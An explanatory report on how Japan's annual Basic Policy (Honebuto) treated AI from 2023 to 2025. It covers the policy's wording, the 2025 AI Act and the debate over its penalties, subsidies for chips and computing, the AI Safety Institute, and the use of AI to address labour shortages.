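# AI commitments in Japan's annual economic and fiscal policy (Honebuto), 2023 to 2025

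## How the Basic Policy works, and its first commitments on generative AI in 2023

The Basic Policy on Economic and Fiscal Management and Reform is the Japanese cabinet's yearly statement of how it intends to run the economy, the budget and its programme of reforms. It usually appears in June. In Japan it is mostly called the *Honebuto*, or "big-boned" policy. Matsumura (2023), in *What Is the Honebuto Policy?*, traces the nickname to Miyazawa Kiichi, the finance minister in 2001, when the government wrote the first edition. Koizumi Junichiro, the prime minister at the time, compared the policy to a big umbrella, and a single edition still covers wages, childcare, defence, nuclear power and tourism, along with the prime minister's current slogan. Generative AI, meaning software that produces text, images or computer code on request, first appeared in the edition of 16 June 2023, which contained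 two sentences on it.

### From draft to cabinet decision

The Council on Economic and Fiscal Policy drafts the Basic Policy. The prime minister chairs the Council, and its other members, according to the OECD, are five ministers, the governor of the Bank of Japan and four experts from business and universities. According to the Cabinet Office's *Council on Economic and Fiscal Policy*, the Council formally responds to questions from the prime minister, who therefore both requests the Basic Policy and leads the work on it. *The Transformation of Decision-Making in Economic and Fiscal Policy* (Kawasaki 2022) treats the Council as an important instrument of the top-down style of government that grew out of Japan's political reforms in the 1990s.

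In 2023 the step from outline to adoption took three weeks. The Council's minutes of 26 May 2023 list an outline on the agenda, and the Council's minutes of 7 June 2023 list a full draft. That draft had blanks for the text on child policy and defence funding because talks on both were still under way. The ruling parties then reviewed the draft. Their review can change the wording. Hoshino (2023), in *Key Points of the 2023 Honebuto*, recalls that a quarrel inside the governing camp over the 2022 draft ended with extra language in the final version. The Council's minutes of 16 June 2023 show that members met at 18:01, approved the revised text and finished at 18:30. Ministers adopted it the same evening by circulating the document instead of holding a meeting.

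None of the main changes that officials listed that evening concerned AI. The AI passage seems to have gone through the party stage without trouble, since the interior minister, Matsumoto Takeaki, was already referring on 7 June to the draft's content on AI development and international rules.

Adoption of the Basic Policy starts the budget season. The Cabinet Office's *Basic Policy on Economic and Fiscal Management and Reform* describes the document as something the government carries out through the next year's budget and through reforms, including regulatory ones. The cabinet issues rules for spending requests in the summer, ministries submit their requests, and the cabinet settles a draft budget in December for the fiscal year that begins in April. The outline of the *Basic Guidelines for FY2025 Budget Requests* (2024), which sets out the July 2024 rules, opens by tying the coming budget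 to the 2024 Basic Policy. The rules also held one large residual class of spending to 90 per cent of the previous year's initial amount. Under such a ceiling, a favourable line in the Basic Policy helps a ministry argue for money but does not guarantee it. The cycle has continued under later cabinets. Under Prime Minister Takaichi Sanae, the Council took up an outline on 25 June 2026, according to its minutes of that day (2026), and the rules for budget requests five weeks later.

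Ministries heed the Basic Policy because it is a cabinet decision, and Article 66 of the constitution makes the cabinet collectively responsible to the Diet, Japan's parliament. The Cabinet Secretariat's collection of Diet answers on cabinet disunity contains the official interpretation. An official of the Cabinet Legislation Bureau, the government's in-house legal adviser, told a parliamentary committee in 2001 that ministers may air personal views as politicians but follow the cabinet's policy as ministers. The Bureau's head said in 2007 that all cabinet members have to act as one. A ministry therefore cannot openly pursue a contrary policy, and the penalty for trying is political. A later cabinet, however, can make a different decision.

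The 2023 edition's statements on AI placed no legal duties on private companies, because only a law passed by the Diet, or an order based on such a law, can do that.

Much of the detail is in companion documents, which may set out plans that the Basic Policy leaves vague. The main one in 2023 was the Grand Design and Action Plan for a New Form of Capitalism, Prime Minister Kishida Fumio's growth programme, which the cabinet adopted on the same evening. The Cabinet Secretariat's *Follow-up on the Growth Strategy, etc* (2023) lists smaller measures with dates. The Integrated Innovation Strategy, the government's yearly plan for science and technology, covers research policy.

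### Reading the verbs

Nearly every sentence in the Basic Policy ends in a promise, and the promises vary considerably in strength. The weakest common verb is "consider". In the Cabinet of Japan's *Basic Policy on Economic and Fiscal Management and Reform 2023* (2023), the government promised to consider what legal framework it needed to keep the smartphone app market open to competition. It could have kept that promise by holding meetings and concluding that no law was necessary.

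A promise to "promote" something commits officials to activity, and it is very hard to break unless it includes a date or a number. Anyone can check the cabinet's promise to promote the move of local governments' core computer systems to a common standard, for example, because the text sets a date of the end of fiscal 2025.

"Support" generally means public money or practical help, as in the promise to support purchases of electrified cars and the building of charging stations. The text sometimes includes the amount, as with the 1 trillion yen for startups, but often does not.

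The firmest of the four is "submit a bill". In the *Follow-up*, the government said it would promptly submit a bill amending the National University Corporation Act. Readers can check whether the government did so, though the Diet decides whether the bill passes.

When the policy combines verbs, the weaker one usually determines how strong the commitment is. One of the late additions of 16 June said the government would *consider* submitting a bill on teachers' pay, which is only a promise to study the idea. A target date can make a commitment stronger. The cabinet said it would consider extending employment insurance to people who work under 20 hours a week, but it set a target of fiscal 2028 for doing so, which is close to a decision.

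### The AI paragraph

The 2023 paragraph on AI is about seventy words long in the official English translation. It comes at the end of a subsection on digital transformation, after government log-in systems, mobile phone charges, blockchain tokens, the national identity card, local government computing and a possible digital yen. The last of its three sentences is about international data flows and has little to do with AI.

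The first clause promises to lead international discussions, including the Hiroshima AI Process, which the Group of Seven (G7) had begun weeks earlier under Japan's presidency to agree on rules for advanced AI. This is a pledge of diplomatic effort. As chair, Japan could call the meetings, but their outcome depended on six other governments and the EU.

To "promote the development, provision and use of generative AI", the government would also "promote appropriate responses to various risks of AI, as a guardrail". The cabinet did not specify which risks it meant, who would respond or how. The stated purpose suggests that the cabinet saw protection against harm as a condition for wider use. The cabinet's Japanese original (2023) is slightly more tentative than the translation, with a phrase meaning "so to speak" before "guardrail".

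The remaining two clauses concern the use of AI and the means of building it. In the English version, the government is to strengthen "AI development capabilities, including the optimal use of AI" and the expansion of computing resources and data, which makes use seem like part of development. The Japanese can also be read as setting two separate aims, using AI well and building the capacity to develop it. This reading is probably right, because the expert paper behind the passage covers the two in separate chapters. The Japanese verb is also softer, closer to "seek to strengthen".

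The paragraph does not include a sum of money or a deadline, or mention a law. Other parts of the document are more specific. A few paragraphs earlier, the cabinet set a June 2024 deadline for reviewing about 10,000 legal provisions that still required paper or physical presence. The chapter on science lists AI first among the fields where the government would "drastically expand" investment together with business, but it also gives no figure.

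Timing must partly explain why the paragraph is so thin. Council members knew the subject deserved more space. On 7 June the economist Yanagawa Noriyuki told them that generative AI would require far-reaching reorganisation in government as well as in companies, and the industry minister, Nishimura Yasutoshi, argued that a shortage of workers would push firms towards tools such as ChatGPT. The paragraph includes neither point.

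### Where the wording came from

The paragraph's footnotes cite the communiqué of the G7 summit in Hiroshima, dated 20 May 2023, and a 26 May paper by the AI Strategy Council, the government's new panel of AI experts. They do not cite an older text that covers many of the same topics.

The Liberal Democratic Party's *The AI White Paper* (2023), published in April by a project team of the main ruling party, called for a new national AI strategy and a "command tower" to run it. It cited American plans to spend $2.6 billion on computing for AI and a British plan worth £900 million, and recommended building more computing capacity in Japan for public bodies and companies to share. It also asked for more Japanese-language training data, partly because foreign image generators drew Japanese shrines badly, and urged the government to use its G7 presidency to shape international rules.

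The party team also noted that Japan had no binding law aimed at AI, and asked the government to examine where legal measures might be necessary. It named three areas: serious violations of human rights, national security, and interference with the democratic process. The 2023 Basic Policy includes neither the point about binding law nor the request.

The international part of the commitments came from the communiqué, in which the G7 leaders told their ministers to set up the Hiroshima AI Process and to hold discussions on generative AI before the end of the year. The cabinet was therefore promising to lead work that was already under way.

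Most of the wording of the Basic Policy's AI passage comes from the AI Strategy Council's *Tentative Summary of AI Issues*. The summary said that Japan should lead the international discussion through the Hiroshima process, that "guardrails" were needed, and that the government's most important role in AI development was to provide computing resources and data. All three points reappear in the Basic Policy, some nearly word for word. The summary bears the same date as the outline of the Basic Policy, and the full draft went before the Council on Economic and Fiscal Policy twelve days later, which left little time to do more than condense the summary.

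What they left out was mostly the part about risk. The experts had a list of seven concerns:

- leaks of confidential or personal information
- more sophisticated crime
- disinformation
- cyberattacks
- the handling of AI in schools
- copyright infringement
- unemployment

The government's advisers also proposed an order of action. Developers, providers and users would first assess risks themselves. The government would immediately apply existing laws and guidelines where they fitted, and where existing law might fall short, it would consider a response, taking other countries' approaches into account. The advisers also suggested looking at outside certification and audits, and warned that finding enough electricity for the computers was a problem. The cabinet's version reduced all of this to "appropriate responses" and "computational resources". It did not mention that the advisers leaned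 towards self-regulation first, or that they had left new law as a possibility.

### What followed by the spring of 2024

The international promise produced the clearest result. The AI Strategy Council's *AI Strategy: Issues and Responses* (2024), a review of its first year, records that the G7 approved a comprehensive policy framework on 6 December 2023, after ministerial meetings. The framework includes guiding principles and a code of conduct, both voluntary, for organisations that develop advanced AI. Japan secured this agreement before its G7 presidency ended, although the Basic Policy had set no deadline.

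The guardrails against risk were the AI Safety Institute (AISI), set up in February 2024, and the AI Guidelines for Business, issued that April. The Personal Information Protection Commission had already used existing law to caution OpenAI on 1 June 2023, two weeks before the cabinet adopted the Basic Policy. The government began promoting the use of generative AI among its own officials. An agreement among ministries in May 2023 let them try services such as ChatGPT on information of the lowest confidentiality level, and a second version in September extended the trials to the middle level. Companies were slower. The Council's review cites a PwC survey in which 54 per cent of Japanese firms were using generative AI or planned to, against 92 per cent in the United States.

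The money went to computing, where Japan started from a low base. Matsuo Yutaka, the University of Tokyo professor who chaired the AI Strategy Council, described the shortage at the meeting of 16 June 2023. The graphics processors in Japan's main data centres, the chips on which developers train generative AI, had a combined capacity of about 1 exaFLOPS, or a billion billion calculations per second. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) had that day announced support that would triple this capacity. Even then, Matsuo said, Japan would have considerably less than OpenAI alone.

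The supplementary budget for fiscal 2023 provided a larger sum, 116.6 billion yen, for a fund that subsidises cloud computing under Japan's economic security law. The government approved six plans in April and May 2024.

| Recipient | Maximum subsidy (billion yen) | Planned capacity (exaFLOPS, half precision) |
|---|---|---|
| Sakura Internet | 50.1 | 16.85 |
| SoftBank | 42.1 | 25.00 |
| KDDI | 10.24 | 7.68 |
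| Highreso and Highreso Kagawa | 7.7 | 3.19 |
| RUTILEA and AI Fukushima | 2.56 | 1.01 |
| GMO Internet Group | 1.93 | 0.75 |

The six plans total roughly 54 exaFLOPS and 114.6 billion yen, with four-fifths of the money going to Sakura Internet and SoftBank. This is far more computing power than Matsuo's 1 exaFLOPS, but the comparison is loose because he did not specify the numerical precision. The plans had also only been approved, the machines were not yet running, and a small part of the planned capacity was outside the subsidy. The same supplementary budget gave 40 billion yen to expand ABCI, a public AI supercomputer with about 3,000 users.

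METI created GENIAC, the Generative AI Accelerator Challenge, to give Japan more people who can train AI models. The programme began in February 2024 and pays for computing time. Its first call provided 8.4 billion yen for seven recipients, including startups, and covered the whole cost for small firms and half for large ones. A further call offered 1 billion yen to three more recipients, covering two-thirds of the cost for small firms and half for large ones. The first call paid for time on Google Cloud and the second for time on Microsoft Azure, so at this stage public money for Japanese AI development went to American cloud companies. METI did not tie later rounds to particular providers. *Securing Japan's AI Competitiveness and AI Safety* (Tsuruoka, 2025), a METI presentation, describes the first round as basic training for the country's developers and reports that more than 300 people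 gained experience of building models in it.

It is hard to say how much of this spending the Basic Policy caused. The paragraph supported such spending, but the computing fund and the ABCI money came through a supplementary budget, outside the regular December cycle that the policy is meant to guide, and GENIAC drew on an existing fund for post-5G technology. METI also announced its first support on the day the policy was adopted, so it had clearly not waited for instructions. The safest reading is that the cabinet endorsed work the ministries had already begun, and that the endorsement helped them when they later requested more money.

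Data projects received less money and progressed more slowly. The National Institute of Information and Communications Technology received part of a 10 billion yen allocation to turn about 880 terabytes of web pages, collected since 2008, into clean Japanese training text. By May 2024 its largest finished dataset was 2.9 terabytes, and it expected to begin supplying companies soon. The Cabinet Office opened a contact point in December 2023 for developers who wanted to train AI on government data, and had received four enquiries five months later.

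## The 2024 commitments on AI rules, investment and safety

The Cabinet Office's *Basic Policy on Economic and Fiscal Management and Reform 2024* (2024), which the cabinet adopted on 21 June, was the first Basic Policy with a heading for AI, "AI and semiconductors". The two paragraphs under it run to about 230 words in English, three times the length of the 2023 passage.

In the first paragraph, the cabinet largely repeated its 2023 promises to strengthen research, data, computing infrastructure and the use of AI, and added the training of skilled workers. It then turned to rules and international work. The second paragraph is about money, and much of it concerns chips. Near the start, the translation misleadingly pairs competitiveness with "security", but the Japanese word, *anzensei*, means safety here.

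### A promise to examine

On rules, the cabinet upheld "the principle that businesses engage voluntarily" under the AI Guidelines for Business, while "advancing the evaluation of regulatory frameworks as guardrails". The English wording could easily suggest that officials already had regulations to evaluate. The Japanese original (2024) is more open, because the government would examine *seido no arikata*, roughly "what form a system should take", and a *seido* can be a statute, a certification scheme or a set of guidelines. The verb is *kentō* ("consider"), a familiar and weak term.

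The 2024 Honebuto does not promise an AI bill, or use for AI the firmer language it applies to other subjects. In the paragraph after the one on AI, it promises to consider "legislative measures" for chips. Elsewhere, it aims for the early submission of a bill that would let a majority of creditors restructure a company's debts.

The Guidelines had been published two months earlier. According to the *Overview of the AI Guidelines for Business, Version 1.0* (2024), by the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications and METI, they merged three earlier sets of guidance, from 2017, 2019 and 2022. They contain ten common principles, including safety, fairness, privacy and transparency, and separate advice for companies that develop, provide or use AI. Companies are supposed to match their precautions to the size and likelihood of each risk, but the Guidelines are not legally binding. The two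 ministries describe them as a "living document" and published the first update in November 2024.

Two months before the Basic Policy, the ruling Liberal Democratic Party had asked for more in its *AI White Paper 2024* (2024). The white paper also started from voluntary action, but its project team wanted the government to develop the "minimum necessary legal framework for AI models with extremely high risks". The idea came from a working group of lawyers and an academic. In a draft on legal governance written that February, Tonomura, Okada, Ikugai and colleagues (2024) described how the European Union, the United States and China were moving to regulate frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, and asked whether Japan needed to do the same. The Basic Policy closely follows the white paper's summary in pairing competitiveness with safety, but it omits the proposed legal framework.

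Officials had meanwhile worked out a middle position on AI rules. A May 2024 government paper reviewed options for high-risk developers, for providers and users, and for AI that criminals were likely to misuse, and argued that guardrails and innovation were compatible. On 4 June, the cabinet adopted its yearly science plan, the *Integrated Innovation Strategy 2024* (2024). In its AI chapter, the government undertook to monitor other countries' use of both soft law, such as standards and guidelines, and hard law, and to examine the form of Japan's own system in that light. A new study group under the AI Strategy Council would start this work that summer. Medicine, self-driving vehicles and finance would have their own reviews if the technology made them necessary.

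The Basic Policy cites this strategy, so its clause about guardrails is best read as a summary of the strategy. The Basic Policy does not mention that hard law was one of the options, or that the government had set a date for the work to begin.

### From study group to statute

The government set up the study group in July 2024, and it first met on 2 August. Prime Minister Kishida gave it four principles: balance risk and innovation, keep the rules flexible, stay compatible with other countries, and have the state buy and use AI properly. Matsuo Yutaka chaired both the study group and the AI Strategy Council. The members included Tonomura Keiji and Ikugai Naoto, two of the lawyers and academics behind the ruling party's February draft, so the group knew the case for regulating frontier models.

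The study group heard from 15 people and organisations in three sessions between 23 August and 12 September. They included Google, Microsoft and Meta, the Japanese AI developer Preferred Networks, a bank, a parcel company, the city of Kobe and several academics. No trade union, consumer body or artists' association was among them, although one member of the study group came from an association of consumer advisers. Other government panels were handling copyright. By the group's next meeting, on 26 December, members already had a draft to discuss. After a public consultation, the group completed its interim report at its seventh meeting, on 4 February 2025.

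The report recommended that the Diet quickly pass a narrow law. It would give the government's "command tower" for AI a statutory basis, with power to ask other ministries for cooperation and a duty to write a national strategy. The state would issue guidelines based on the Hiroshima AI Process. It would also collect information about how companies were developing and using AI, investigate serious incidents, advise the companies concerned and inform the public. The group's members thought these last tasks needed a legal basis because they would fail unless companies, including foreign ones, cooperated. Existing statutes and the ministries that enforce them would cover everything else.

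The cabinet approved a bill little more than three weeks later, on 28 February 2025, and the Diet passed it on 28 May, eleven months after the promise to examine the matter. By then Ishiba Shigeru had succeeded Kishida as prime minister. His cabinet went further than the 2024 wording required by introducing legislation.

The AI Act follows the interim report closely. It creates an AI Strategic Headquarters, chaired by the prime minister and made up of all ministers, and requires the government to adopt an AI Basic Plan and draw up guidelines in line with international norms. Under Article 16, the government must study AI technology, analyse cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and interests, and use its findings to give guidance, advice and information. Article 7 requires companies that develop, provide or use AI in their business to cooperate with the government's measures.

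If an AI service's output injures many people, officials can investigate, ask the developer for an explanation, recommend changes and publish their findings. The developer has a legal duty to cooperate, but the Act sets no fine for refusing and does not let officials order the service off the market. It also does not require developers to test a model or obtain a licence before release.

The EU's law, also called the AI Act, works very differently. It bans some uses, requires assessments before high-risk systems go on sale, and places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than a set amount of computation. Tonomura and colleagues put its maximum fine at 35 million euros or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover.

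### The argument over penalties

The study group favored a light law partly because Japanese companies have a reputation for taking compliance seriously. Members feared that a new rule would make companies hold back from research and services that it did not forbid. Rules with penalties also have to be precise, and precise rules take time to write in a field that changes quickly. For example, the group doubted that the amount of computation used to train a model was still a good measure of risk, since developers were producing powerful models at smaller scales. It therefore wanted legal restrictions only where it could not expect voluntary efforts to work.

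Low use was also a problem in Japan. The interim report cites a government survey in which 9.1 per cent of individuals in Japan had used generative AI, compared with 46.3 per cent in the United States and 56.3 per cent in China. Existing law already covered a good deal of AI misuse. Police and prosecutors had treated faked sexual videos of celebrities as defamation and copyright infringement, and had applied the criminal code to a computer virus written with the help of generative AI.

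The report treats the over-compliance of Japanese firms as common knowledge and gives no evidence for it. It also acknowledges that foreign companies supply much of the generative AI used in Japan. It is not obvious, either, that rules would reduce use. In a KPMG survey of 17 countries that the report reproduces, only 13 per cent of Japanese respondents thought current laws were enough to make AI safe to use, the lowest share of any country. In another survey, of 620 people with little or no wish to use generative AI, 22 per cent chose a proper system for monitoring and auditing it as something that might change their minds. The lack of rules may therefore be part of the reason some people avoid it. The often-quoted figure of 77 per cent of Japanese who think AI needs regulation is weaker evidence, because it was in the middle of the range for the 17 countries and does not show what sort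 of regulation people had in mind.

The main criticism of the Act is that it depends on the goodwill of the companies it is meant to oversee. A cautious Japanese manufacturer will probably answer the government's questions, but a developer with no office in Japan and little interest in its reputation there can ignore them. The study group itself worried that it would be hard to get some foreign companies to cooperate.

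The criticism is most serious for frontier models. The interim report contains a table of 14 risks from AI and the statutes that apply to each. The table lists many laws for a fake image of an election candidate, but only the Basic Act on Suicide Prevention for a person who kills themselves after becoming absorbed in conversations with an AI. It lists none for the loss of human control over an AI with general abilities equal to a person's. The Act changes little about this last entry, although the ruling party had wanted hard law for such systems in 2024.

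Supporters of the design can reply that a duty written into law influences companies even without a penalty, as the study group argued, and that fines under other statutes still apply. They can also point out that the group treated the law as a first step and wanted the government to find out what was happening and keep studying further rules. This seems a good answer for harms that build up in public view, such as fraud, where the state can investigate some cases and then legislate. It is much less convincing for an accident that is very serious the first time it happens.

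### Chips, computing and 10 trillion yen

The government committed more firmly to funding than to rules. It said it "will focus on providing" large, planned support for AI and chips over several fiscal years, and the Japanese ending, *okonau koto to suru*, is close to "has decided to provide". Multi-year support matters because Japan budgets one year at a time, while companies need about a decade to plan, build and fill a chip factory. But the policy's paragraph on this support gives no amount, and the phrase "while securing the necessary financial resources" leaves open where the money would come from.

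The next two promises are weaker. The cabinet would consider legislation for the mass production of next-generation chips, a clause in the draft that Reuters' *Japan considers new legislation to back advanced chipmaking* (2024) highlighted in early June. The cabinet would also consider making more use of *shutsuyūshi*, officially translated as "investments and loans". The first half of the word means taking a stake in a company. When the state gives a grant, it pays part of a project's cost and does not normally expect repayment. As a shareholder, it can make a profit or lose its whole investment, and as a guarantor, it pays only if the borrower fails to.

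The amount came five months later, on 11 November 2024, when Ishiba announced a plan to support chips and AI with 10 trillion yen (about $65 billion) by fiscal 2030 (The Japan Times, 2024). Under a draft of the plan, the government also intended to submit bills on next-generation chips to the next session of the Diet, a firmer commitment than the earlier wording, "consider". The cabinet approved the framework on 22 November as part of an economic package. According to the OECD's entry on the *AI and Semiconductor Industry Strengthening Framework* (2026), it covers seven years and is meant to bring about more than 50 trillion yen of public and private investment over a decade. Mobile World Live, citing Reuters, noted that the draft claimed an economic impact of about 160 trillion yen and did not explain how the government would pay for the plan. Both larger figures are hopes about how companies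 will respond, and only the 10 trillion yen is a commitment of public support.

About 6 trillion of the 10 trillion yen is for grants and commissioned research, and at least 4 trillion is for equity and loan guarantees, which are not spending in the ordinary sense. The equity and guarantees required new legislation. In April 2025 the Diet amended the statute on information processing to let the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), a public body, invest in companies that mass-produce next-generation chips and guarantee their loans. The same legislation set up a government account for chip and AI support, which partly settled how the support would be funded.

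The obvious beneficiary was Rapidus, a state-backed company building a factory in Hokkaido where it hopes to make chips of the 2-nanometre generation. By February 2025 the government had decided to give it 920 billion yen for research and development, according to JIPDEC's *METI's Digital Policies for Fiscal 2025* (2025), a seminar report. Rapidus does not sell computing time to AI developers, and its funding does little for a startup that needs processors this year.

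The table separates the main sums as far as the budget documents allow. The rows overlap because some of the chip money comes from the research programme, so adding them up would count that money twice.

| Support | Billion yen | Mainly for |
|---|---|---|
| Six cloud computing plans, approved in spring 2024 | 114.6 | AI computing |
| Chip factories, four supplementary budgets, fiscal 2021 to 2024 | about 2,170 | Chips |
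| Rapidus research and development, decided by February 2025 | 920 | Chips |
| METI research programme, fiscal 2024 supplementary budget | 991.6 | Chips and AI models |
| METI research programme, fiscal 2025 initial budget | 161.7 | Chips, computing and AI models |
| METI research programme, fiscal 2026 budget | 673.8 | Chips and AI models |

METI's June 2025 overview of chip policy gives the factory total and lists six approved projects, including the first, in Kumamoto, which could receive up to 476 billion yen. For the research programme, METI's summary of the fiscal 2024 supplementary budget mentions AI only as generative models for robots and describes chip design and manufacturing at greater length. The ministry does not divide the 991.6 billion yen between AI and chips. Still, Rapidus alone had been promised eight times as much as all six cloud plans together, which strongly suggests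 that the "AI and semiconductor" framework is mostly about semiconductors.

The OECD entry lists 72.5 billion yen for AI supercomputers at five companies. That equals the total for the spring 2024 cloud plans excluding SoftBank's, so the government appears to have approved the money before the framework existed.

The clearest evidence of action on the promise of planned, multi-year support is the shift of funding into the regular budget. Chip and AI support had relied heavily on supplementary budgets. The government draws these up late in the year and can easily leave the support out of the next one. The OECD entry puts METI's regular budget for the two fields at about 330 billion yen in fiscal 2025 and 1.23 trillion in fiscal 2026. The ministry's budget documents for fiscal 2025 and 2026 show the same shift in the research programme, whose initial budget roughly quadrupled. The Diet still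 votes on the money each year, but companies can plan around a regular budget line with more confidence.

### What the cabinet asked of the AI Safety Institute

AISI appears once in the 2024 text, in the sentence on diplomacy. The government would take a leading role in international rule-making, "including safety assessments using the AISI". The cabinet did not promise the institute a budget or a specific number of staff, or ask it to test any particular model.

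Kishida had announced the institute in December 2023, a month after Britain held the first international summit on AI safety. It opened on 14 February 2024 inside the IPA, which later gained the power to invest in chip companies. Its first director, Murakami Akiko, describes its work in *AI Safety in Support of Japan's AI Strategy, and an Introduction to the AI Safety Institute* (Murakami 2024). AISI supports ministries by studying how to evaluate AI and helping to write standards. It also gathers what Japanese companies and universities have learned about safety, and deals with its counterparts abroad. By October 2024 it had written a guide to red teaming, in which testers attack a system as a hostile user would, and had worked with the United States to compare Japan's Guidelines with the American framework for managing AI risk.

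Murakami, who remained an executive at the insurer Sompo Japan when she took the post, says AISI does no research and development of its own. For technical work it relies on agreements with four national research institutes, including RIKEN. She put the British institute at about 100 people, the EU's AI Office at about 60 and the American institute at about 30, with plans for 80. AISI started with a few dozen at most, which is respectable next to the American figure but small for a body that the government's innovation strategy calls the central institution for AI safety in Japan.

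The AI Act did not change AISI's legal position. AISI cannot require a company to hand over a model or delay a release, so it can evaluate a commercial system only with the developer's consent. The study group expected AISI to keep investigating and publishing, and to assist the new headquarters, which now holds the authority to ask companies for cooperation.

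## The 2025 pledge to use AI against labour shortages and in rural areas

By June 2025 the cabinet was presenting AI as one answer to a shrinking workforce. The Cabinet of Japan's *Basic Policy on Economic and Fiscal Management and Reform 2025* (2025) cites a projection that the working-age population (ages 15 to 64) will fall by about 14.8 million between 2025 and 2045, a loss of a fifth or more. The cabinet wants the economy to grow by over 1 per cent a year in real terms. If the number of workers fell as fast as that age group, output per worker would have to rise by a little over 2 per cent a year to meet that goal.

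In the 2024 edition, the Cabinet Office had already urged trade associations in transport, hotels, food service and other short-staffed industries to write their own plans for wider use of AI, robots and other automation. It also offered subsidies for labour-saving equipment that firms could choose from a catalogue. In 2025 the government had its own plans for each sector, which included figures.

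### Sixty trillion yen, mostly other people's

The Labor Saving Investment Promotion Plan covers 12 sectors, including restaurants, hotels, retail, transport, construction, health and care. The cabinet said the public and private sectors would invest about 60 trillion yen in productivity over the five years to fiscal 2029 to reach the plan's targets.

The cabinet's revised *Grand Design and Action Plan for a New Form of Capitalism* (2025) defines the 60 trillion yen as investment that raises the productivity of small and medium-sized firms, on the basis used in an official survey of such firms, so ovens and booking systems can count as well as AI. The cabinet did not say how much of the money would be public. The Japan Times, which reported the figure before the plan came out, wrote that the government would "call on" the public and private sectors to spend it. Small firms buy equipment every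 year, so even if the total reaches 60 trillion yen, it will be hard to tell how much the policy added.

A government progress report on the sector plans, with data up to March 2026, gives the first results. Ministries list their main subsidies for fiscal 2025 and, in most sectors, the investment that each one brought about. This investment adds up to roughly 280 billion yen, nearly half of it from small manufacturers outside the food industry. The 60 trillion yen target implies an average of 12 trillion a year, so the subsidised projects come to a little over 2 per cent of the yearly average. The target could still be met, because unsubsidised investment also counts and a few sectors, including elderly care, give no investment figure, but the government has direct influence over only a small part of the total.

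Under the fiscal 2025 supplementary budget, the government renamed its IT introduction subsidy the "digitalisation and AI adoption subsidy". It has made nearly 20,000 awards under the subsidy, worth about 39 billion yen, across 11 lines of business. The ministries do not separate AI from ordinary software in these figures, and most of their examples are ordinary software or machinery, such as stock-control tools and cleaning robots. Exceptions include a salon mirror that uses AI to preview a haircut, and a robot hand that uses camera images to set how hard it grips food before the food goes into the fryer. The progress report does not give the share of small firms that use AI, which would be the most useful figure.

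### Too few workers, too little office work

In the 2025 policy's passage on the labour market, the cabinet acknowledged that generative AI might take over human tasks and reduce demand for some office workers. The policy thus treats AI as both a way to ease labour shortages and a possible cause of lost office work. It does not estimate how many jobs might be lost or when.

The two ideas are compatible if people who lose office work move into occupations that are short of staff, but the retraining measures only partly support this. The government promised to make more courses in digital skills, including AI, eligible for training benefits, and to let non-regular workers across the country take vocational courses online. It also promised to expand a programme run by universities and companies so that about 3,000 people could complete it every year. This is an increase from the 2024 edition,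 which aimed for around 3,000 participants by the end of fiscal 2025, but the programme is still very small for a national labour market.

An accounts clerk who learns to use AI may become better at the job or move to a software company, but neither outcome gives a bus company another driver. The cabinet addressed the shortage more directly when it planned to train "advanced essential workers", its term for frontline staff who earn more by using digital technology, and promised to raise official prices in care and childcare so that employers could pay more. The Cabinet Secretariat's five-year wage plan lists training for these workers and retraining for AI under the same heading. But the labour-market passage sets no target for how many people should move from office work to frontline work, so nobody will be able to check whether the policy has connected AI retraining with frontline jobs.

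### Whether the machines save labour

Many of the first-year targets in the sector plans measure publicity. The ministries responsible for restaurants aimed to tell 280,000 businesses about the available support and counted 486,439 notices. Over the same period, they certified one business plan under a scheme that has a target of 100 by 2030. The larger goals for fiscal 2029 measure output, but most are in nominal terms. Restaurants, for example, are supposed to raise labour productivity by 35 per cent from its fiscal 2024 level, and they can move towards that goal by charging more for the same meals. Inflation of 2 per cent a year would account for about 10 of the 35 percentage points.

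Some indicators are closer to actual working practice, and the results are mixed.

| Indicator | Target | Latest result |
|---|---|---|
| Bus and taxi labour saved, in drivers | 2,000 a year | 500 (March 2026) |
| Truck drivers' waiting and loading time | 2 hours on half of all trips, fiscal 2030 | About 3 hours, flat from 2020 to 2024 |
| Care providers using digital tools or care robots | 50% in 2026 | 31.2% (March 2025) |
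| Childcare facilities with all four basic digital functions | 20% by fiscal 2026 | 11.7% (fiscal 2024) |
| Car repairers with business support systems | 76% by fiscal 2025 | 90% (February 2026) |

The bus and taxi figure is the only direct estimate of labour saved. Operators received 1.36 billion yen in subsidies for 576 projects and invested 5.6 billion yen, and the transport ministry estimates that they saved the work of 500 drivers. The ministry does not explain the calculation or attribute any of the saving to AI. For trucks, the flat waiting times mostly predate the plan, so they are better evidence of the size of the problem than of the policy's effect.

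The best data are on elderly care. A fiscal 2025 survey found monitoring devices in 47.2 per cent of residential and overnight services, up from 30.0 per cent three years earlier. These sensors let night staff visit residents when something happens instead of making fixed rounds. The share of services with devices that support care workers' other tasks rose faster, from 10.2 to 56.4 per cent. The health ministry spent 19.9 billion of the 20 billion yen set aside for care technology and related support, so the money has reached providers.

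It is much less clear that staff work fewer hours as a result. Overtime across all care providers averaged 6.8 hours a month in October 2024, slightly above the 2023 level of 6.4 hours, which the ministry wanted not to exceed. Providers that qualify for a special payment for productivity work averaged 4.69 hours in fiscal 2024, but they may well have been better run before they bought any equipment.

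The ministry also ran trials of productivity measures, mainly with technology, at 108 care facilities in fiscal 2025. Only 12 of the trials used AI, and the progress report includes neither the hours saved nor a comparison with other facilities. The ministry intends to collect more evidence before it revises care fees in fiscal 2027. But it has already decided to make productivity efforts or cooperation between providers a condition for extra wage support under the fiscal 2026 fees.

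Individual businesses report larger savings. One restaurant used an online system to cut the time it spent on bookings from 60 minutes a day to three. A builder using an excavator that controls its own digging depth needed roughly one fewer assistant, depending on the site, and spent about 30 per cent less effort correcting mistakes. Ministries chose these cases as good examples, so the cases show what is possible in favourable conditions but are weak evidence of what the average firm would save. The 12 sectors do not include local government, where staff shortages are one reason for the cabinet's rural policy.

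### New technology in rural areas first

The rural measures are part of Regional Revitalization 2.0, the Ishiba cabinet's ten-year programme for areas outside greater Tokyo. The cabinet argued that machines that replace workers are most useful in the places losing people fastest. It promised to bring automated driving, drones and AI into practical use "in rural areas above all else", and to build "digital lifelines" across the country to support these technologies. In the 2024 edition, the lifelines included road corridors with priority lanes for automated vehicles, and air corridors for drones.

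The 2024 edition also set dated targets for automated driving. The government would plan and carry out automated driving on ordinary roads at about 100 locations in fiscal 2024. By fiscal 2025, every prefecture would have year-round automated driving or a plan for it, and full services would begin by fiscal 2027.

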